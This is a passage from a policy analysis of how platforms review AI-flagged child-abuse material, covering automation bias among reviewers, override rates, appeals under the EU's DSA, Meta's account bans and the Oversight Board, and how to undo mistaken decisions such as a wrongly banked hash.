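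The closest test comes from advertising. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) describe in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* how their company checks AI-generated video ads for errors in the product shown. One reviewer checked the same 60 ads twice, two weeks apart, and marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes when the software's findings were on screen, compared with 19% when they were hidden. Reviewers as a whole accepted 75% of the software's findings about products, but only 46% of its flags were right in a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing its output.

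Some of the extra marks were surely correct. The ads probably contained more defects than the separate set, and Agarwaal and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the acceptance was misplaced trust. The reviewer also tired without the software's help, marking 25% of scenes in the first third of the session and 12% in the last. Hiding the software's findings therefore has a drawback, which in child protection could be a missed detail that shows a child in danger.

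Experiments with planted errors can show when suggestions help people's decisions and when they harm them. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to report illegal posts under the correct provision of German law. One group saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale, and another saw arguments for and against several provisions.

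| Share of correct answers | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggested provision | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The single suggestion was slightly better when the AI was right (a difference that could be chance) and far worse when it was wrong. Taken at face value, the figures mean it gives more correct answers overall only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. When a classifier looks for something very rare, most of its flags can be wrong, so a design that needs a reliable classifier is a poor choice. Plausible mistakes, where the suggested provision was close to the right one, did the most damage. Flagging a harmless picture of a naked child is presumably a mistake of this kind.

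Trained reviewers may resist an AI's wrong labels better than ordinary users do. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a tutoring experiment in which expertise helped only a little. Participants saw only the AI's label, and when it was wrong, tutors also answered wrongly 66% of the time, compared with 76% for crowd workers.

Other results are more favourable. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined court cases in which one side had not responded. People with an AI assistant relied on some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and the gains from correct advice outweighed the losses. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. Such an average gain does little for someone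 whose account the company closes after a wrong flag, because that person needs the reviewer to disagree with the software, and the software does not help reviewers when it is wrong.

How the tool presents its output seems to matter more than whether it offers any. Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too much on the software when it showed them its label, confidence and explanation, but not when it showed only the search results and evidence it had gathered. Even this evidence stopped helping as raters gained practice, so a company would have to keep testing what the tool shows its reviewers.

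For the rash photograph, the company could likewise show the reviewer the file and any context it may lawfully use, and ask for an answer before revealing the score. The reviewer could then look again at what the software had detected and change the answer, and the system would keep both answers. This preserves an independent judgement and gives a tired reviewer a second chance to notice something they missed.

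Hiding the score does not make the review fully blind, because a reviewer whose queue contains only flagged files still knows that software flagged each one. The company could mix in unflagged files. This is reasonable for public posts, but with private albums, employees would be looking at family pictures that nobody had reason to suspect.

### How a reviewer can contest a flag

Rottier and colleagues recommend giving reviewers clear ways to disagree with automated decisions and to call in colleagues when unsure. A "dismiss" button is not enough, because a reviewer may not know whether the decision is wrong. The reviewer of the rash photograph, for example, might have been unable to tell whether it showed abuse or was meant for a doctor.

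A reviewer first needs a "cannot decide" option. Without one, she has to record her doubt as a yes or a no, which later readers will take for a finding. The Dutch experts put doubtful ages under "other", which avoids false accusations but makes a suspected 15-year-old look the same in the record as an obvious adult. Chandrasekaran justifies the classifier's own "to be decided" answer by arguing that an unnecessary referral usually leads only to a review, while an unjustified decision can trigger an action.

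Reviewers must also be able to use this option without being penalised. Jain and colleagues let raters say that they could not assess a sentence confidently, but asked them to avoid that answer and counted it as an error. That makes sense in an experiment on accuracy, but a company that scored its reviewers this way would encourage them to guess.

When a reviewer cannot decide on an item, it should go to another person rather than keep a lasting "undecided" label. The IWF's "exploitative" category shows how the use of such a label can grow. According to *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, the IWF began applying it in October 2025 to some non-criminal images, including images where it is highly confident, but not certain, that the person is a child. Within about two months it had put more than 72,000 images in the category, including some it had earlier assessed as lawful. The category was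 for internal use, but the IWF intends to share the information with industry, and a platform could easily block such an image as if someone had found it illegal.

Next, the reviewer should give a reason, and confirming a flag should take as much effort as dismissing it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one wrong accepted more incorrect figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy did not suffer. In content review, accepting an incorrect flag lets a false accusation stand, and a reason field that appears only after "dismiss" would encourage reviewers to do that. For either answer, a few set reasons and one line of free text should be enough.

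The case then goes to a second reviewer who has not seen the first reviewer's opinion and does not answer to the same manager. The IWF's five-person quality assurance team reports to a different director from the rest of its hotline. This is a sensible model, because the manager responsible for clearing the queue has an interest in quick agreement. The second reviewer should be able to see more than the first, such as the neighbouring pictures in the album. This intrudes further on the parent's privacy, but less than a mistaken report to the police would.

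In the meantime, the company can stop anyone from sharing the picture and leave the account open. The referral needs a short deadline, perhaps the end of the same shift, because a child may be in danger and American law requires the company to act quickly once it knows of apparent abuse.

Who can overrule whom should be clear before the first dispute. A reasonable arrangement has the following rules:

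- One reviewer can dismiss a flag, and a different team rechecks a random sample of dismissals.
- Closing an account, sending a report or listing a hash takes two reviewers who answer independently.
- If they disagree, a third from outside the team decides, and can also answer that the evidence is insufficient, in which case the company does none of the three.
- A manager who disagrees can reopen the case but has to add a signed entry with a reason, and cannot edit anyone's vote.
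- A dismissal also binds the software. A new version of the classifier may not send the same file back to the queue unless the rule or the evidence has changed.

Without the last rule, reviewers would have to be right every time the company updates its classifier, because a single mistaken approval by one reviewer would be enough for the software's classification to prevail.

These checks only work if reviewers have time to do them. One of the Dutch experts reported having reviewed 120,000 images the day before and having probably missed something. Over an eight-hour day, that is about four images a second, too fast to study each one. Speed targets should exclude referred cases, and managers should not treat a high number of referrals as poor performance. Bonuses do not make up for a lack of time. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants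 had no meaningful effect, though the researchers note that it may have been too small.

Finally, reviewers should learn how their cases ended. If the company accepts the paediatrician's letter on appeal, the person who wrote "no innocent purpose visible" should hear about it. A reviewer whose doubts turned out to be justified should hear too, because people who never see a referral change anything will probably stop referring cases.

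### What an override rate near zero means

The override rate is the share of the software's flags that reviewers reject. For Google's hash matches in 2024, it was about 0.5%. A rate that low could mean that the hash list is excellent or that reviewers approve nearly every flag.

Consider two invented platforms with 10,000 flags each, whose reviewers never reject a correct flag:

| | Good classifier, careful reviewers | Weaker classifier, hurried reviewers |
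|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong flags that reviewers reject | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Harmless files confirmed as abuse | 0 | 900 |

Planted test items distinguish careful reviewers from hurried ones. Each platform adds 200 files known to be harmless to its queue, each with a false flag and a realistic score. The careful reviewers reject nearly all of these false flags. The hurried reviewers on the second platform reject about 20, so they catch roughly 10% of wrong flags. Dividing that platform's 1% override rate by this 10% catch rate gives an estimate that 10% of its flags are wrong, or 1,000 flags, of which reviewers confirmed 900.

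The estimate depends on how closely the test items resemble real errors. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of misspelt figures, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the rules to recognise. If a platform planted easy items and measured a catch rate of 82%, an override rate of 1% would suggest that 1.2% of flags were wrong. If its real errors were of the difficult kind, the true figure would be 3.2%. Pictures of cats would therefore test little more than whether reviewers are paying attention. Realistic items have to resemble family and medical pictures of children, and the platform needs a lawful basis for using them.

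Reviewers should know that they are being tested but not be able to recognise the test items. The system has to label each test item in a way reviewers can't see, so that a wrong answer never closes an account or sends a report to NCMEC. The results should lead first to changes in the screen, the rule or the workload, because if nine out of ten reviewers fail the same item, the reviewers are unlikely to be at fault.

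A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because it can mean that the classifier is poor or that reviewers are dismissing real abuse. Testing for the second problem would require planting known CSAM, which a platform generally may not keep for testing, although police forces and hotlines hold it lawfully. The platform can instead send a sample of dismissed flags to a second reviewer, who doesn't know the first decision, while it still lawfully has the files.

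### The cost of another look

Each additional review exposes another person to material that may show child abuse. Repeated exposure can cause lasting harm like that seen in therapists who work with trauma victims. All 14 experts interviewed by Rottier and colleagues spoke of psychological strain, and 13 mentioned the growing volume of material. One participant called triple verification a "massive waste of time and reviewers".

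Organisation E dropped its third review after an internal evaluation found that it added little. Dropping it reduced the work each file required of staff. The experts were evenly divided, with seven favouring two reviews and seven favouring three. Those who preferred three mostly cited the consequences of a mistake, and several suggested adjusting the number of reviews to the difficulty of the case.

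Two blind reviews, with a third only when the first two disagree, would capture much of the benefit of three. If reviewers disagree on 10.6% of files, as the Dutch experts did with votes hidden, 1,000 files need 2,106 viewings instead of 3,000, which reduces exposure by about 30%. The procedure misses files on which two reviewers agree but a third would have objected, so it suits clear material better than borderline ages and poses.

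Rottier and colleagues would reserve blind triple review for criminal investigations and generally accept double review for hashes used in automatic removal. Arguably the order should be reversed, because a court will look at the evidence again before it convicts anyone, whereas software acts on every copy that matches a listed hash without a person checking. By that reasoning, the rash photograph needed its most careful review before the company listed its hash.

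Some measures protect reviewers without reducing accuracy. Grouping near-identical files lets reviewers look at one picture instead of twenty. Earlier research cited by Rottier and colleagues found that blurring images or showing them in grey reduces distress without making reviewers significantly less accurate, although a reviewer may still need the unaltered image to recognise a rash. Other measures record less detail. The IWF records the age and sex of each child in a single image, but for a video it records only the most serious category of abuse and a few general markers, partly to protect its assessors. Anyone who later contests a video's classification therefore has less recorded detail to draw on.

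## How the people affected can appeal

Even careful reviewers see only what is on their screens. A parent who photographed a child's rash knows why the photograph exists and can get a letter from the paediatrician to prove it. An appeal may therefore be the first time that someone who can change the decision learns the most important fact.

To reach that person, the parent has to receive a notice, understand the reasons in it and submit a complaint that leads to a second decision. If that decision is also wrong, an outside body or a court may hear the case. A failure at an early step blocks the later ones. For example, if the company sends its notice only to the email account it has just closed, the parent may never find out how to appeal.

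### The route under the DSA

For online platforms, the DSA regulates most of these steps, and Article 20 covers complaints. Platforms must accept complaints electronically and free of charge for at least six months after informing the user of the decision. Users can complain about removed content, reduced visibility and closed accounts. People who reported content can also complain if the platform refused to act.

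If a complaint gives the platform sufficient grounds to conclude that the content was neither illegal nor against its terms, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make these decisions solely by automated means. It must then send the user a reasoned answer that mentions the outside bodies. Article 20 sets no deadline in days for this answer and doesn't require someone other than the first reviewer to make the second decision.

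Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified. Using it costs the user little or nothing, and the body should normally decide within 90 days. The platform has to engage with it in good faith but does not have to follow its decision. The user can go to court at any stage.

These rules do not cover the parent's private album, so the cloud company offers its appeal form voluntarily, and the DSA does not regulate who reads the appeals.

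### How often platforms change their minds

Users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in roughly two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the figures that very large platforms reported for the second half of 2025 and found that the platforms had fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decisions, or 39.1%. The rates behind this average vary enormously.

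| Service | Complaints, second half of 2025 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Many of the reversals at the shopping services probably concern product listings, which have little to do with a person accused of child abuse. Without Google Shopping, SHEIN and Amazon, the overall rate falls to about 35%. Maynard had to leave out Google Search, which matters more. The overall rate would be 28% if Google Search had rejected every complaint and 56% if it had accepted every one. The 39.1% therefore does not show that platforms have become more willing to correct themselves since the Commission's count. Both totals also rely on the platforms' own reports,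 and the reversal rates cover only decisions that people complained about, so they are not error rates for all decisions.

Neither count separates out child safety cases, so the parent cannot use either one to estimate their chance of winning an appeal. A company that thinks almost every child safety flag is right may review these appeals less closely than appeals with lower stakes.

On appeal, reviewers also check decisions against the company's own rules far more often than against the law. The Commission reports that 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms. An appeal against the removal of the rash photograph could therefore fail even if the reviewer believed the paediatrician's letter, because the nudity rule makes no exception for medical pictures.

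Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms, after a warning, to stop processing complaints for a time from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the half-year, 1.52 million of them by YouTube. A person who sends the same appeal five times because nobody explained the refusal could look much like someone abusing the system.

### Winning because the platform sent nothing

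Very few people take a dispute beyond the platform's internal complaint process. Maynard counts 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints with a known outcome. Of the 7,770 that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform, but this may have more to do with missing evidence than with platforms being wrong.

Appeals Centre Europe is a certified body that handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. When it accepts a case, it asks the platform for the disputed content. If nothing arrives within 30 days, it may issue a default decision in the user's favour. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* breaks down its decisions as follows:

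| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

Its staff disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where they saw the content (1,714 of 2,907). Counting the default decisions as ordinary wins would raise the rate to 88%. Maynard's figure of 85.5% covers all such bodies and does not separate out default decisions, so it is probably inflated in the same way.

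A default decision shows only that the platform failed to send the content, not whether the content broke a rule. An abuser whose platform ignored the request would get the same result as the parent, so the decision can't clear the parent's name. A platform can also easily dismiss it because nobody examined the case. Appeal statistics should report defaults separately, as a measure of how well platforms cooperate.

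The problem is worst for account closures. The Centre received more than 14,000 requests to review suspended accounts, of which over 5,000 fell within its scope. It obtained the content and decided on the merits in fewer than 150 of these, or under 3%. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 disputes. According to the Centre, platforms sometimes say they cannot find the content or send only the text of the user's profile. The Centre also rejects some platforms' argument that closures for repeated violations fall outside Article 21.

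The Centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it could examine, compared with 52% for removed content. Platforms may be more careful before they close an account, but they may also find it easier to send evidence when it supports them. The 35% is weak evidence about the thousands of closures that nobody outside could check, because the Centre examined so few cases and platforms effectively chose them.

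Platforms may not act on the Centre's ruling even when the person appealing wins on the merits. Three civil society groups brought the Centre more than 1,000 disputes about hate speech that platforms had left online. The Centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 68% of them, but it knows of only a handful of cases in which the platforms acted on its ruling. Platforms have acted on other rulings. For example, a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of a nude photograph in December 2025, and Meta restored it in March 2026 after the Centre found that it complied with Meta's rules.

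The parent could not use the Centre even if the rash photograph had been public, because the Centre does not accept disputes about child sexual abuse material. If the platform had cited only its nudity rule, the dispute might qualify, since adult nudity is one of the Centre's most common subjects, but the Centre could still exclude a picture of a child. The platform's choice of label can therefore determine whether an outsider may check that label, and users given the most serious label have the least access to review. The Centre also excludes disputes about hacked accounts, so a user whose account was closed after an intruder uploaded abuse images could not use it either. Other certified bodies set their own scope.

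### Meta's account closures

Meta usually closes an account after repeated violations, but for some violations, including posting child sexual exploitation content, one is enough. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) calls this a "one and done" approach. The Board, a panel that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, received more than 750 public comments on the case. Many came from people who said Meta had banned them for child exploitation although they had never posted anything like it. Some said Meta had denied their appeals within moments.

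Journalists have reported similar cases since 2025. In WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook*, a private tutor and a college student in Maryland describe losing their Instagram accounts over alleged child exploitation. When the student asked what she had done, Meta refused to say, citing privacy and security. Both got their accounts back after the station contacted Meta.

A nutrition coach in New Zealand waited nine months to learn that her account had been suspended over a post of her toddler running around at the beach, according to FutureFive's *Businesses exhaust options over suspended Meta accounts* (2026). By then she had filed several appeals, verified her identity, paid for Meta's support service and sent a lawyer's letter to California. She regained the account about two days after her member of parliament followed up, but cannot say which of her efforts worked. She told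 the reporter that Meta could simply have asked her to remove the post.

Other users blame hackers. A woman in Denver told the television station Denver7 that somebody had logged into her Facebook account from another city while she slept. Her downloaded data suggested that the intruder had uploaded illegal images during an identity check. Meta closed the account within hours and rejected her appeal almost immediately.

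These reports come from the users themselves, and guilty people also claim to be innocent. The Board calls many of them anecdotal, and nobody can use them to work out how many of Meta's bans are wrong. But when Meta restores an account only after a reporter calls, the ordinary appeal has probably failed. An appeal rejected within seconds is weaker evidence that the ban was wrong, because software can check a file against a hash list that quickly, but it does suggest that no person read what the user wrote.

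### What the Oversight Board decided

The Board's decision of 4 June 2026 was its first on a permanent account closure, but the case was very different from the tutor's and the coach's. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta had promised in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) to implement the Board's decision, but the Board upheld the closure, so there was nothing to change.

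Everything useful to a wrongly accused user is in the Board's general principles. It made no formal recommendations, because the case was a pilot, although several news reports use that word. For appeals, it proposes that companies should:

- let users explain in writing why the decision is wrong, and offer labels for common exceptions, such as news reporting;
- keep the reasons, the user's record of violations and the appeal open to them after the account closes;
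- tell users what part automation and any government request played;
- give priority to human review in borderline cases, above all where one violation is enough to close an account.

The Board also criticises the lack of intermediate penalties. Meta told it that Instagram does not temporarily suspend users for breaking the rules, and that the only step before permanent closure is a ban on live video. The Board suggests making an account read-only for a time instead. With a read-only account, the New Zealand coach could have removed the beach video and kept her business contacts while Meta looked at her appeal.

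MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports that Meta welcomed the decision, pointed out that the Board had upheld its closure of the account, and promised an update after reviewing the proposals. FutureFive reported on 30 October that Meta had not answered questions about whether it would adopt them. Denver7 quotes Meta as saying that having different people review appeals in more of its processes could create "increased operational burden". The station presents this as a response to the June decision, but it probably concerns an earlier case, because Meta was answering a formal recommendation and the June decision contained none.

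Users cannot yet bring their own account closures to the Board. Board member McConnell confirms in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that it has no mandate to accept them. McConnell also gives Meta some credit for a new AI assistant that shows users why their content was removed and how they can appeal.

On 2 December, the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced another case, about an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture. This one may lead to formal recommendations, but a human reviewer made the original decision and the user never appealed. In the June case, the Board received no statement from the account holder. Neither case therefore shows what happens when an innocent person appeals against a false accusation.

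### Should software decide the first appeal?

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta said in March 2026 it would give AI more power both to judge accounts and to handle appeals. A Meta spokesman said the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He said older tools had banned all five accounts The New York Times had asked about.

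Even if Meta's claim is true, users can learn very little from it about their appeals. The claim does not include how many mistakes the staff made, on what kind of content, or whether the comparison covers appeals at all. Software might be much more accurate than people on spam and less accurate on family photographs. If an appeal fails to correct a mistaken ban, it does not matter to the user that an older tool made the mistake.

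Suppose human staff wrongly close 1,000 accounts and the new software would wrongly close 870. If every user appeals and Meta runs the same software on the same material, it will probably reach the same result and leave all 870 accounts closed. The Oversight Board makes the same point about repeating an automated process with the same inputs. If a different person or system reviews the appeals and corrects only half of the staff's mistakes, 500 accounts stay closed. A working appeal therefore helps users far more than a 13% improvement in the first decision.

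The best argument for automation is volume. McConnell says Meta disables billions of accounts a year, most of them presumably fake or used for spam. Automated answers are also immediate, which matters to someone whose income depends on an account. In the EU, though, the volume of appeals is less overwhelming than it sounds. The Commission counted 165 million appeals, or about 226,000 a day. If each took three minutes, as long as the first review of the rash photograph, all the platforms together would need about 1,400 people working eight-hour shifts each day. Careful reviews would take longer and require staff who speak many languages, but most of these appeals do not concern a closed account or a serious accusation.

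EFF, the American digital rights group, wants human moderators to decide every appeal. The Board is more open to AI, provided that the AI considers the user's written explanation and people handle borderline cases. The DSA falls between these positions. It allows software to help with any complaint but not to decide one alone. One user in Constantin's article ran her business from Portugal. Meta rejected her appeal after a week and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." If no qualified person took part, the rejection breached Article 20 of the DSA.

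A sensible compromise for ordinary content would let software grant appeals but not refuse them. A wrongly removed holiday photo could return within seconds, and a person would review the appeals that the software did not grant. Read literally, Article 20 also requires human involvement when the user wins, and the person who reported the photo might insist on it. The compromise does not work for suspected child abuse, because offenders would soon learn which explanation makes the software reopen an account.

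In those cases, software should only prepare the appeal for review. It can find the decision record, check whether somebody logged in from an unusual place before the upload, translate the letter and put urgent appeals first. A person who took no part in the first decision should then decide the appeal. Meta's objection about operational burden has some force if this rule covers every deleted comment, but much less if it covers only closed accounts and reports to the police, where a mistake harms the user far more than a second review burdens the company.

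### An appeal for the rash photograph

The cloud company could design its appeal form as follows, taking the DSA's complaint rules as a minimum.

| Part | What the company provides |
|---|---|
| Which picture | Record number, upload time, name of the album and a short factual description |
| Access | A link to a contact address outside the closed account, open for at least six months |
| Grounds | Boxes for "medical", "family", "not a child", "somebody else uploaded it" and "wrong account", with space for an explanation |
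| Evidence | Upload of letters or appointment confirmations, with the diagnosis blacked out if the parent wishes; no copies of the picture |
| Warning | The company may have to give the parent's answers to the authorities |
| Decider | A trained employee from another team |
| Time limit | Seven days for an answer, or a message explaining the delay |
| Result | A separate decision on the picture and on the account, with reasons and further routes |

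The notice has to describe the picture instead of showing it, because the company would be sending out another copy if the picture did turn out to be abuse material. "An image that you uploaded that morning" is too vague if the parent uploaded six. "Uploaded at 08:41; a child of about two, unclothed from the waist down" identifies the photograph without accusing anyone. The form should also ask the parent not to attach the picture, since the company already has a sealed copy that an employee can find by its record number.

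The warning is needed because the parent's appeal, unlike one over a deleted comment, is a statement about a suspected crime and carries legal risk. The parent may want to speak to a lawyer before making it. Every child safety notice should include the same warning and say that the company reports some material to the authorities but does not confirm individual reports. Because everyone receives the same text, it does not reveal whether the police are investigating the parent.

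The Board's principle that users should learn about government requests cannot apply fully during a secret inquiry. The company can withhold the inquiry and the classifier's threshold, but it must tell the parent which picture it means and which rule the picture broke, because the parent cannot answer without knowing these. If the police lawfully require the company to withhold even that, it should suspend the appeal instead of rejecting it. Otherwise the parent would lose for failing to answer an undisclosed accusation. The company should record who asked for secrecy and when it ends, keep the album, and reopen the appeal on that date.

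Suppose no such restriction applies and the parent sends the paediatrician's letter on 16 September. The second employee opens the sealed copy and writes down what it shows before reading the first reviewer's reason. She then reads the letter. An offender could forge such a letter, so she checks that its date and the child's age fit the picture. If she still has doubts, she asks the parent for permission to call the practice, and finds the number herself instead of using the one on the letter. She should ask the parent any remaining questions before refusing the appeal.

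In this case the letter is genuine, and the company replies:

> A different employee has reviewed the image and read your paediatrician's letter, which shows that you took the image for a medical appointment. We have therefore withdrawn the decision to close your account. The image remains removed, because section 3 of our policy prohibits images of naked children whatever their purpose. You can ask us for a medical exception, complain to your data protection authority or go to court.

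The employee also withdraws the findings that led to the report to NCMEC and the hash listing. The company should not wait for the parent to ask about the report, since the parent may not know it exists and the company may have to leave it out of its reply.

If the parent had ticked "somebody else uploaded it", a medical letter would be irrelevant and the login records would be the main evidence. A login from an unknown device minutes before the upload would support the claim but not prove it, since an offender could use a second phone. The employee would therefore also check for password changes and other activity around that time. If the picture is illegal, the company could still reopen the account while keeping the file off its service and its report in place, with a correction about who probably uploaded it.

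If the company refuses the appeal, the parent can ask the data protection authority or a court for a binding order to make the correction. Going to court can be slow. Danny Mekić waited about nine months for his judgment against X. The parent should also tell the company to keep the evidence beyond its planned deletion date.

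## How to undo a decision inside one organisation

When the second employee accepts the paediatrician's letter, the parent has won the appeal but still can't log in. The company has to find everything its systems did because of the September decision and undo each effect separately. A single classification can have at least seven effects inside the company, often in different systems.

### What one classification sets off

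One of these effects is an entry in a matching bank, which is a company's own hash list with instructions for how software should handle each match. The times in the table are rough estimates for a company that has prepared for reversals.

| Effect | Can the company undo it? | Time needed | What it must have stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of a file | Yes, while a copy exists | Minutes | The file, its place in the album, captions and sharing settings |
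| Lower visibility | The setting, but not the lost audience | Minutes | The earlier setting and the date of the change |
| Strike, a mark that counts towards later penalties | Yes, along with penalties that relied on it | Minutes to hours | The decision behind the strike and every penalty that counted it |
| Account closure | Yes, until the company deletes the contents | Hours | Files, contacts, settings and the username |
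| Closure of linked accounts | Yes, within the same limit | Hours | Why the company linked the accounts, and which closure came first |
| Entry in a matching bank | Yes, but past matches need separate work | Minutes for the entry, days for the matches | The entry number in the record of every match |
| Training label | The label, but a trained model only by retraining | Minutes for the label, weeks for the model | Which datasets contain the label and which models used them |

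An organisation that deletes a mistaken strike can easily overlook the penalties that depended on it. For example, a social network might close accounts at the third strike, and a user might receive strikes in March, May and July. If the May strike was a mistake, the user had only two valid strikes in July, so the network has to reopen the account even though the July strike was correct. A single faulty classifier could issue all three strikes in an afternoon. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* warns that automation works so quickly that violations can pile up and disable an account.

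The effect of a training label appears last. If the company trains its next classifier on confirmed flags, the rash photograph becomes an example of abuse. One picture among thousands will hardly change the model, so correcting the label before the next training run is usually enough. If the company finds hundreds of mislabelled medical pictures, it should retrain the classifier and distrust its scores for such pictures until then.

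### The steps of a reversal

1. Add an entry that withdraws the decision, and leave the original in place.
2. Pause anything that could repeat the decision.
3. Trace every effect that depended on it.
4. Restore what the company took away.
5. Tell the people affected.
6. Check that the reversal worked.

For the parent's account, the first step could look like this:

| Entry | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|
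| 118204-B | 14 September | Closes the account under section 9 |
| 118204-B/1 | 18 September | Withdraws 118204-B from the start; medical purpose shown; decided by staff number 2951 |

Software follows the newest valid entry, and anyone who opens the old record sees the withdrawal first. If the paediatrician's letter later turned out to be forged, a third entry could cancel the withdrawal. If the company deleted the first entry instead of withdrawing it, nobody could explain why the account was closed for four days, and it could not count the closure among its mistakes.

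A decision can also stop applying without having been wrong from the start. If the company adds a medical exception to its nudity rule in November, it can put the photograph back, but the September removal followed the rule at the time. The company therefore withdraws the decision only from November, and can choose whether to cancel penalties imposed under the old rule. But if a decision was wrong from the start, the company has to reconsider every penalty that relied on it.

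The company pauses the hash before restoring the file because some systems scan stored files as well as new uploads. If the hash were still active in the bank, the software could remove the restored file again within the hour.

Tracing often leads to people who never complained. Suppose that on 15 September the grandmother saved her copy with the same company, and the software matched it to the new bank entry and closed her account. The record of that match contains the entry number, so a search for the number finds her. The search has to continue until it finds no further effects, because the company may then have closed a tablet account because it was linked to hers.

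The company should reconsider each decision on the resulting list, not reverse them all automatically. If it had also closed the grandmother's account for sending spam, that reason would still apply. The parent's photograph stays offline under the nudity rule, so the company should not mark its hash as "ignore", which would exempt the picture from every rule. It should record that the picture is not abuse material, so that neither a hash match nor a new classifier score can lead to another closure on that ground.

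The grandmother needs a separate message because she has no pending appeal for the company to answer. The company can tell her that it closed her account because of an error in its own list, without mentioning the parent or the child's rash.

Someone who did not carry out the reversal should then check it. The parent's album held 3,000 pictures, so it should now hold 2,999, with the old captions and sharing settings. Searching the bank for the photograph's hash should return no abuse entry. The checker should repeat that search a week later, because restoring a backup can bring back an entry that staff have removed.

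### The cartoon that stayed in the bank

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes how Meta corrected individual decisions for weeks without correcting their source. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the National Police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed the cartoon because it matched an image in the company's bank for criminal organisations.

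A reviewer had put the cartoon in the bank by mistake. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters this kind of bank, so either the safeguard failed or two people made the same error. CDT (2022), an American digital rights group, thought the bank was probably Meta's own rather than the database that companies share to fight terrorism. If so, Meta could have corrected the entry without asking anyone else.

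The software also removed other identical copies. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 times, or 98%. The user in the Board's case was presumably one of the five who lost. In that user's appeal, Meta dropped its original reason for the removal but kept the cartoon offline under its rule against inciting violence, a decision it later admitted was also wrong. The outcome for the same picture therefore depended on who reviewed the appeal, and none of the 210 successful appeals led Meta to remove the cartoon's entry from the bank.

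Meta had a warning system, which alerted its engineers to the removals and successful appeals at around the time the user's post disappeared. When the Board raised the case a month later, nobody had reviewed the entry, and it is unclear whether the engineers had told the people who could judge the cartoon. Meta reversed the remaining removals, and the strikes and feature limits that came with them, only after the Board selected the case. People who had never appealed got their posts back because the Board happened to choose somebody else's case. Meta barred the Board from disclosing how many there were.

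Repeated successful appeals over one bank entry must therefore trigger a review of the entry itself. The Board recommended this but left the numbers to Meta, and a small calculation suggests that they can be low. Suppose software pauses an entry when at least three of the first five appeals succeed. If the entry is correct and reviewers wrongly grant 5% of appeals, the chance of a needless pause is about 0.1%. If the entry is wrong and reviewers grant 98%, as they did for the cartoon, the software will pause it practically every time. Meta could have learned from five appeals what it had not acted on after 215. (The calculation assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes.)

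For child abuse material, one successful appeal should start the review, rather than five, because a family photograph may match only one other account. The company should keep blocking matching files during the review, because a complete pause could let known abuse material circulate if the appeal was wrongly granted. But a person should look at each match before the company closes an account or sends a report.

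The Colombian alert also shows that someone needs to be responsible for acting on a warning. The software should automatically pause the entry or restrict its effects, then assign the review to a named team with a deadline.

### What Meta changed

Meta has adopted parts of this approach. Its response to the decision, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that pauses a group of matching images after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is reasonable. Meta expected that more of the teams running its banks would adopt the feature. When staff clear an image, they also move it to an "ignore" bank so that software takes no action on later copies.

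Meta (2023) declared the recommendation on repeated appeals complete that November, but its update did not give the rates that trigger a review. By the end of 2024, Meta had a tool that paused a bank entry when it matched a large volume of harmless content. Meta expected staff to review the entry within 36 hours, which is much faster than a month if they meet the target.

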